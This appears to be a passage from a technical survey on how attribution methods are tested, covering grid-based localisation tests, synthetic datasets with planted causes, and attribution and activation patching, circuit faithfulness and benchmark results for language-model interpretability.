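The near-perfect results on DiFull are less impressive than they look, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected cell is exactly zero and any method that multiplies by it must pass. DiFull also ignores how a method distributes scores within the correct cell, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge when they call it a necessary but not a sufficient condition. For example, in networks that end in average pooling, the plain gradient at the last convolutional layer is the same at every position. This uniform map should score 0.25 in the pointing game, but on DiFull the map is zero outside the correct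 cell, so it gets a perfect score despite being uniform inside that cell.

LRP's pass is less reliable than the other methods' because its scores depend on how the network is implemented. Rao and colleagues show that one can build a network with the same outputs in which LRP gives high scores to pixels that have no influence.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Published comparisons usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and integrated gradients to the pixels, which gives Grad-CAM the easier task. Rao and colleagues found that at the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient times activation localised about as well as Grad-CAM in the pointing game. When they applied Grad-CAM to the input, its median score on VGG19 was below 0.25, the score of a map that spreads attribution evenly.

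The methods' agreement at the last layer of ResNet-152 is expected, because they coincide in networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer. The result for VGG19 is more informative because its classifier isn't linear.

Rao and colleagues also plotted the average localisation score at every depth for seven networks. The score rose steadily towards the last layer for integrated gradients and gradient times activation, while Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM scored poorly until near the end. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, the earlier version of the study by Rao, Böhle and Schiele, found the same convergence near the last layer on the smaller VGG11 and ResNet-18.

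Much of the difference between early and late layers seems to be noise that cancels out over a large enough area. On VGG19, blurring the pixel map from integrated gradients made it localise better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The best blur used a window 257 pixels wide, wider than each 224-pixel photograph in the grid, so the blurred map could show little more than which cell was correct. Blurring gradient times input also helped on VGG19, but not on ResNets or on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, which recentres the activations around zero. Rao and colleagues suggest that this recentring makes the signs of individual contributions nearly random.

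LRP was the exception, with high scores at every depth. But it localised poorly, especially at the input, when its propagation rule gave little or no extra weight to positive contributions. Rao and colleagues think the successful versions work because they preserve the signs from the last layer down to the input, while neglecting the negative contributions in between. If so, a high score at the input partly repeats the easy result from the last layer and is weak evidence that LRP describes the early layers correctly.

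### Planted causes

Researchers can also build the answer into the training data. Yona and Greenfeld placed two small photographs side by side, one from a group that included espresso and bananas, the other from a group that included baboons and payphones. The label always came from the photograph in the first group, so a network could do well only by using that photograph and ignoring the other. The gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only that photograph for the trained network, but both photographs for an untrained one.

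The network was about 77 per cent accurate, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among the five classes. It must have used the right photograph most of the time, but nobody knows what it used on the images it got wrong. Researchers who plant a clue should therefore confirm that the network relies on it, for example by moving or removing the clue and checking that the prediction changes accordingly.

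Backdoors are easier to confirm, because adding the attacker's pattern to an image changes the prediction. In the BayLIME experiments, LIME's highlighted area only partly overlapped the pattern. But the whole pattern may not be the right answer. If the network had learned to respond to only one corner of it, a faithful explanation would highlight just that corner and get a lower score.

The closest equivalent for concept scores comes from Bai and colleagues, who trained a small network on a known weighted sum of two concepts. Concept gradients came closer to the correct slopes than concept activation vectors did. The correct effect of a concept is harder to determine in photographs, where concepts usually appear together.

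Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) get closer to photographs in *FunnyBirds*, with 50,500 computer-drawn birds. Each bird has a beak (4 versions), eyes (3), feet (4), wings (6) and a tail (9). They chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations at random as species. They can redraw any bird without its beak, and a beakless bird is in-distribution because the training data included birds with missing parts. If several species match the remaining parts, the network learns to give them equal probability.

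To test correctness, Hesse and colleagues mainly add up the scores within each part and correlate these totals with the drop in the species' logit when that part is missing. They applied their framework to 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The methods included Grad-CAM, RISE and integrated gradients.

They caution that these drops only estimate the true importance, because using them assumes that the network treats each part separately. The design of the dataset makes this assumption doubtful. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are species, so a bird without its eyes still matches only one species about 96 per cent of the time, and a bird without its tail about 86 per cent. Because the remaining parts usually identify the species whichever single part is missing, the parts can substitute for one another, like wheel and hubcap in the three-feature network.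 Removing one part may therefore cause only a small drop even if the network uses it.

Another of their tests allows for this. It lists every set of parts that is enough to identify the species, measures how much of each set the explanation covers, and takes the highest result as the score. Suppose beak and wings are enough, and so are feet and tail. An explanation that names beak and wings gets full marks even if the network used feet and tail. Naming all five parts also gets full marks, so a separate test penalises explanations that include irrelevant parts.

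*FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to medicine with a synthetic dataset in which the reasons for each diagnosis are known, so researchers can check whether a model is right for the right reasons. But a network can reach the same diagnosis for reasons other than those recorded in the dataset. To judge an attribution method, researchers still have to establish which reasons the network uses.

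All these tests assume that nobody designed the model to produce misleading attributions, but people can design such models for methods that rely on masked inputs, such as LIME.

### Whether the results carry over to ordinary networks

A method that fails a constructed test will also fail on an ordinary network if the failure comes from the method's formula and the ordinary network meets the same conditions. Grad-CAM's failure on DiFull, for example, requires the layers above the one being explained to treat positions differently, as the fully connected layers of VGG16 do. In an unmodified ResNet, pooling gives both dogs the same weight, so both raise the logit and Grad-CAM correctly highlights both. Grad-CAM fails on the DiFull version of ResNet because of DiFull's separate classifiers.

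Success on these tests is harder to generalize to ordinary use. The grid tests use only photographs that the network classifies with near-certainty, but users often want explanations of uncertain predictions. FunnyBirds has only five parts per bird and plain backgrounds with a few added objects. Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic images and found that the networks learned to ignore the extra detail, which left the results mostly unchanged. This is somewhat reassuring, but real photographs also have backgrounds that help identify the object, and training does not push a network to ignore those.

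According to a summary of the FunnyBirds results in Computer Vision News (2023), the ranking of methods may change from one network architecture to another. If it changes even on the same images, there is little reason to expect the best method to stay the same when both the images and the network are different.

For hidden-layer scores, one could avoid some of these differences by building the known answer into only the upper network. The user keeps the trained lower network and real photographs, and replaces everything above the chosen layer with a known function, such as 2·a1 + 3·min(1, a2 + a3) applied to three of the layer's channels. The activations are then exactly what the real upper network receives, including any correlations between channels. If a method gives a high score to any other channel, the error can't be due to unfamiliar inputs. The function would still be much simpler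 than the layers it replaces, so the test would be most useful for ruling methods out.

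## Scoring internal features of language models

In a language model, a hidden feature's value on a similar prompt is a more natural baseline than zero. Researchers can write two prompts that differ in one detail, run the model on both, and copy the feature's value from one run into the other. Most attribution work inside language models now builds on this idea.

Current language models are transformers, which keep one vector per token and update it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. A head compares a query, computed for the current token, with a key for each token it can attend to. A softmax turns these comparisons into attention weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. Attribution methods can assign relevance scores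 to heads, keys, queries and MLP neurons, which researchers call components.

### Activation patching

A good model completes "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to" with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the answer becomes "John". Activation patching runs the model on the first prompt, but replaces one component's activation with its value from the second. It then measures the change in the output, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". If a is the component's original activation and a′ is its value on the second prompt, the effect is

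Δ = g(a′) − g(a),

where g is the rest of the model's computation on the first prompt. If patching one head lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, its effect is −3. This task, indirect object identification (IOI), is one of the most studied in the field.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual argument for this kind of replacement, that the component takes a value it would have on some prompt. But the combination with the rest of the first prompt can still be off-distribution. The choice of second prompt also determines what the effect means. A component that recognises that a name should come next does the same thing on both prompts, so patching it changes little. If the second prompt contained a random name instead, the test would show why the model prefers "Mary" to a random name.

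Each patch takes one run of the model. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a linear estimate,

Δ̂ = ∇g(a) · (a′ − a).

This is gradient times activation with the second prompt as the baseline and the sign reversed. One forward pass on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass on the first prompt gives all the gradients, so scoring every component takes three passes.

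Kramár and colleagues use these scores as a filter, then actually patch the highest-scoring components. Patching identifies components that scored too high, but it misses important components with scores near zero because they are never patched.

Saturated attention can cause such misses. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the first token's attention score is 8 higher than the second's. The softmax gives the first token a weight of 1/(1 + e^−8) = 0.9997. Attending fully to the first token adds 5 to the logit, and attending to the second adds nothing. Patching the first token's key changes the score difference from 8 to −2, which lowers the token's weight to 0.119 and the logit by 4.40. But when the difference is 8, the slope of the logit with respect to it is only 0.0017. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the change in the difference, −10, and predicts that the logit will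 change by −0.017, which is too small by a factor of about 260.

Several repairs exist, and they give quite different results for this key:

| Method | Change in the logit |
|---|---|
| Actual patch | −4.40 |
| Attribution patching | −0.02 |
| Attribution patching with a correction for curvature | −0.10 |
| The same correction in five steps | −4.75 |
| Average of five slopes between the two values | −3.75 |
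| Recomputing the attention weights, then using slopes | −4.40 |
| Relevance propagation with fixed attention weights | 0 |

The prediction also depends on the direction of the patch. At the second prompt, where the lead is −2, the slope is 0.525, so attribution patching starting from that prompt predicts a rise of 5.25 instead of 4.40.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

The newest study of these errors is from June 2026. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write δ for a′ − a and split the error into

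Δ − Δ̂ = ½·δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the Hessian matrix of the output with respect to the activation. They then ask whether the curvature comes from the component's own activation function or from the layers above it. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the scores with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750 per cent.

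Their correction therefore adds ½·δᵀHδ for the whole network. If δ is large, a multi-step version moves from a to a′ in several steps and corrects each one. The table gives some of their results. The error is the average over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
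|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 tested combinations of model and task, by between 4 and 92 per cent. On Pythia-410M it doubled the error, because the change in activation was too large for a single step. The paper reports reductions of 72 to 90 per cent for attention heads, but most of its table doesn't support that range.

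The results for factual recall are puzzling. Only one component moves between a and a′, so by completeness its integrated gradient equals the true effect. With enough steps, both integrated gradients and the multi-step correction should become exact, but both still have errors of about 40 per cent on Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-410M, the error of integrated gradients was about 18.5 per cent, slightly worse with 35 steps than with ten. Curvature probably isn't the cause of these remaining errors. They may arise because the estimated patch differs in some detail from the measured one.

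Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, which divides the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate. The score is 5 for the saturated key, well above their suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89 per cent of the components with errors above 50 per cent, but only 36 per cent of all flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated tokens ranks 7th by true effect and 27th by attribution patching. The reliability score flagged this head, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

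They recommend correcting only the flagged components, and report that this achieves 97 per cent of the improvement with 28 per cent of the computation. But the reliability score includes the correction, so scoring every component requires computing every correction, which the 28 per cent figure seems to leave out.

A more basic problem is that the correction takes two backward passes per component, while an actual patch takes one forward pass and has no error, so it makes more sense to patch a component once it looks suspicious. Zhang and Wang mention a related method, Guided-AP, which uses a few exact patches to learn and correct the systematic errors in the other scores.

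### Two ways to miss an important component

Kramár and colleagues had earlier proposed AtP\*, which makes two changes to attribution patching.

The first change deals with saturated attention. It recomputes the attention weights with the patched key or query and uses the gradient only for the computation after the softmax. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less compute than two forward passes. The result is exact for the saturated key because, in that example, everything after the softmax is linear. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in, this change accounted for most of the reduction in missed attention components.

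This is consistent with Zhang and Wang's finding that a component's own curvature matters little. They compared the two kinds of curvature for MLP neurons, using each neuron's value just before its activation function. Keys and queries feed into a softmax instead, and the success of AtP\* suggests that this step causes much of the attribution error for keys and queries.

The second change deals with cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose its direct effect is 10 and its indirect effect through one later layer is −9, for a total of 1. A linear estimate of −9.9 for the indirect effect is only 10 per cent off, but it makes the estimated total 0.1, so the component seems unimportant.

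To catch such cases, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a ten-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the −9.9 gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.1. The score is (10 + 0.8)/9 = 1.2, so the component no longer looks negligible. AtP\* uses these scores for ranking, so it is a coincidence that this one is close to the true effect.

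Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find and verify the most important components, including the passes wasted on unimportant ones. Attribution patching did better than all the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* improved on it further. The fix for cancellation takes extra compute at the start, which is useful only if there is a cancelled component to find.

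Cancellation matters less over many prompts because it tends to depend on the exact wording. They therefore suggest both changes for a single pair of prompts. For many prompts, they suggest using only the attention fix for attention components and plain attribution patching for MLP neurons.

To check for components that the ranking missed, one can also patch random groups of low-ranked components and compare the results for groups with and without each component. This gives an upper bound on the largest missed effect at a chosen confidence level. The bound assumes that effects roughly add up, so it is less reliable for components that can replace one another, such as features for wheels and hubcaps.

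### Propagation rules for transformers

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. The coefficient comes from a modified backward pass that treats several parts of the network as constants:

- The attention weights are constant, so a head becomes a fixed weighted average of value vectors.
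- The divisor in each normalisation layer is constant, so normalisation becomes a fixed rescaling.
- The activation functions GELU and SiLU multiply their input by a factor that depends on it, and this factor is constant.
- When the network multiplies two quantities, each gets half of the relevance.

RelP takes three passes, the same as attribution patching. On 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models, its scores generally correlated better with the true effects than attribution patching's did, especially for MLP outputs and the vectors passed between layers. The correlation rose most for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, from 0.006 to 0.956.

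The improvement has two drawbacks, both caused by holding the attention weights constant. First, the saturated key gets a score of exactly 0, which is even worse than its score under attribution patching. Second, RelP ignores an earlier component's effect on where a later head attends. The IOI experiment scored the outputs of heads but not their keys and queries, so it couldn't reveal the first problem. The high correlations suggest that the second did little harm on this task.

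You, Zeng and colleagues proved in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (BlackboxNLP workshop, 2025) that the rule for products violates implementation invariance. For example, the product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the scores are (6, 6, 12), but if it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they are (12, 6, 6). Removing any of the three numbers lowers the output by 24, so there is no reason for their scores to differ.

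They also trained two small image networks that used simplified attention without a softmax. The networks computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP is a set of propagation rules that sends relevance through both the attention weights and the value vectors. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.79 between the two networks. Their correlation with leave-one-out effects, which are measured by removing one input at a time, was 0.07 in one network and −0.07 in the other. Integrated gradients gave identical scores in both networks, but the correlation of those scores with leave-one-out effects was −0.37, so satisfying the axiom does not ensure that scores match the effects of removing inputs.

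You et al. then scored the input words of BERT, an older language model, on two sets of reviews. They compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights constant as RelP does. On short film reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, it was 0.26 and 0.25. They blame AttnLRP's lower results partly on its rule for the softmax, a linear approximation that fails when attention changes a lot. The gains from skipping this rule were largest in the middle and later layers.

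These correlations are far below RelP's 0.956, but the experiments measured different things. RelP swapped hidden activations between two similar prompts, while You and colleagues hid whole words, which is a larger change and can produce unfamiliar inputs. Both results support holding attention weights fixed when the scored features aren't keys or queries.

### Dictionary features and attribution graphs

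Attribution methods can score the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of heads and neurons. Few of these features are active on any given token. Kramár and colleagues cite dictionaries with 10 to 20 active features in place of 500 neurons, which can make exact patching practical again.

Marks and colleagues (2024) call the resulting sets of connected features sparse feature circuits. They score features with integrated gradients between the two prompts' activations, which takes more compute in deeper models because it treats each layer separately. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP as a replacement for integrated gradients in Pythia-70M, on subject-verb agreement. RelP took less compute, and the circuits it found were about as faithful.

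Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, show how features influence one another on a single prompt. To build one, researchers freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt, so that the direct path from one feature to a later one contains only linear steps. Multiplying the first feature's activation by the slope along this path gives the exact amount that feature adds to the input of the second feature's nonlinear function.

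The graph keeps the dictionary's residual as separate error terms. The contributions from features, error terms and constants add up to the later feature's actual input. If that input is 10, for example, 6 might come from named features, 3 from error terms and 1 from a constant. The sum is exact, but the graph doesn't show what the error terms represent or which earlier features produced them.

The scores are exact only for the frozen model. In the example with two tokens, raising the contribution of the first token's value to the logit from 5 to 10 increases the logit by 5·0.9997 in both the frozen and the real model. But changing the token's key has no effect in the frozen model, and the graph doesn't show why the head attended to that token.

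Normalisation causes smaller errors. If a layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, the result is (0.6, 0.8). If the first input is set to 0, keeping the divisor frozen at 5 gives (0, 0.8), but the real layer would divide by 4 and output (0, 1).

Researchers therefore check a graph by changing a feature in the original model and comparing the effects on later features and the output with the graph's predictions. If the graph predicts a drop of 2 logits and the output falls by only 0.3, the sums in the graph can still be correct, because the change may have shifted attention or pushed a later feature past its threshold, or other components may have compensated. A successful check applies only to that prompt and to changes of about that size.

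Dictionary features aren't necessarily better to score. Mueller and colleagues tested whether methods could find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Each method selected features, and the researchers copied those features' values from one prompt to another and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. The table gives average accuracy over layers, in per cent.

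| Features | Gemma-2 2B, answer position | Llama-3.1 8B, answer position | Gemma-2 2B, carried digit | Llama-3.1 8B, carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 63 | 69 | 33 | 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 54 | 55 | 32 | 38 |
| Directions trained for the variable | 76 | 74 | 31 | 54 |

The autoencoder features did worse than individual neurons in every column. The autoencoders were public and trained on general text, so ones trained for the task might do better. The directions in the last row show that a better set of features for answer position exists.

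### Faithfulness of a set of components

Researchers often want a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. A connection between two components is called an edge. To test a circuit, they replace everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the measured output, such as a logit difference, and m(nothing) is its value when everything has been replaced. A result of 0 means that the circuit restores none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

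The result depends heavily on the replacement values. In the three-feature network, g(a) = 2·a1 + 3·min(1, a2 + a3), take a circuit that contains only road, at the usual activation (1, 1, 1):

| Replacement values (road, wheel, hubcap) | Nothing kept | Road kept | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Averages (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Another photo, without the road (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 5 | 1 |
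| Another photo, with only the road (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The same circuit gets faithfulness scores from 0 to 1, and each score correctly measures something different. Miller and colleagues raised this problem for transformers in *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (2024), and Mueller and colleagues cite them for the point that the second prompt largely defines the task. A score of 0.9 therefore means little unless the paper also states the kind of replacement and any second prompt used.

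In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) used this measure to compare ways of choosing among the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching also works for edges, but it misses those with flat gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over five blends of the two prompts' input vectors. They aimed for circuits that keep at least 85 per cent of the behaviour with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges.

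On all six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from attribution patching. The gap was about 0.1 for a task about years and at least 0.2 for naming a capital's country. For verb agreement, attribution patching's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, because the method had missed a necessary edge from the input to the first MLP. On IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of only about 0.6, measured by logit difference, compared with more than 0.8 for exact patching.

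EAP-IG's scores weren't consistently closer to the true effects than attribution patching's, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less with the true ranking. It did better on the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit. The average accuracy of the scores can therefore be a poor guide to how faithful the resulting circuit is.

Two circuits can also share many components without being interchangeable. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category (e.g. diamonds are gems) had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

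A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. If one component raises the correct answer's logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2, leaving out both doesn't change the output. Hanna and colleagues select edges by the absolute value of their scores to avoid dropping such pairs, but say that completeness is hard to test.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compare methods over circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. They plot faithfulness against size and use two measures:

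- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

CPR is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the full model, so CMD is the better measure of agreement with the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports private-test results for the same benchmark, in which EAP-IG gets a CPR of 3.20 for IOI on Gemma-2 2B. Averaged over sizes, its circuits preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did, presumably because they left out components that work against that name.

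The table gives CMD for several methods. The last column measures how well the scores separate edges inside a known circuit from those outside it, in a model trained to contain that circuit (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Llama-3.1 8B, simple multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, easy science questions | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
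| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The version of EAP-IG that blends inputs did best overall, but on Llama-3.1 8B, plain attribution patching beat it on simple multiple choice and matched it on easy science questions. Scoring whole components did badly, partly because including a component also includes all of its outgoing edges, which makes the circuit large.

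A method can also get a CMD near zero even if its smallest circuits are unfaithful. Half of the area comes from circuits with more than half of the edges, and only 1 per cent comes from the range that Hanna and colleagues aimed for. A method whose circuits restored nothing with up to 1 per cent of the edges and everything from 2 per cent would have a CMD of about 0.015. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 can therefore matter a lot to someone who wants a small circuit, but the benchmark's average doesn't show whether they come from small circuits or large ones.

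All these circuits were tested by replacing values with those from a second prompt, which gave an advantage to methods that used the same kind of replacement while searching. For IOI on GPT-2, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched with second-prompt values and 0.29 when it searched with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the first search matches the test. The result doesn't show that searching with averages would do worse in a test that also used averages.

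Three teams entered circuit methods in the 2025 shared task. One averaged the scores of several methods, with and without a slower method that learns which edges to remove. This raised CPR for IOI on GPT-2 from 1.85 for EAP-IG to 2.43, but hardly changed CMD. Another team rescored edges on resampled data, dropped those whose scores kept changing sign, and replaced the usual greedy selection of edges with an optimisation procedure. Arad and colleagues note that its CMD was especially strong, at 0.01 to 0.04 for IOI on all four models. But on simple multiple choice with Llama-3.1 8B, its CMD was 0.45, five times that of plain attribution patching.

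Exact patching has no approximation error, yet it did poorly on Qwen-2.5 and worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results may have suffered because it is slow and was run on fewer examples. They also point out that it measures each edge alone, while building a circuit involves removing thousands of edges together. If two edges can replace each other, both look unimportant when measured alone, and the circuit leaves them both out.
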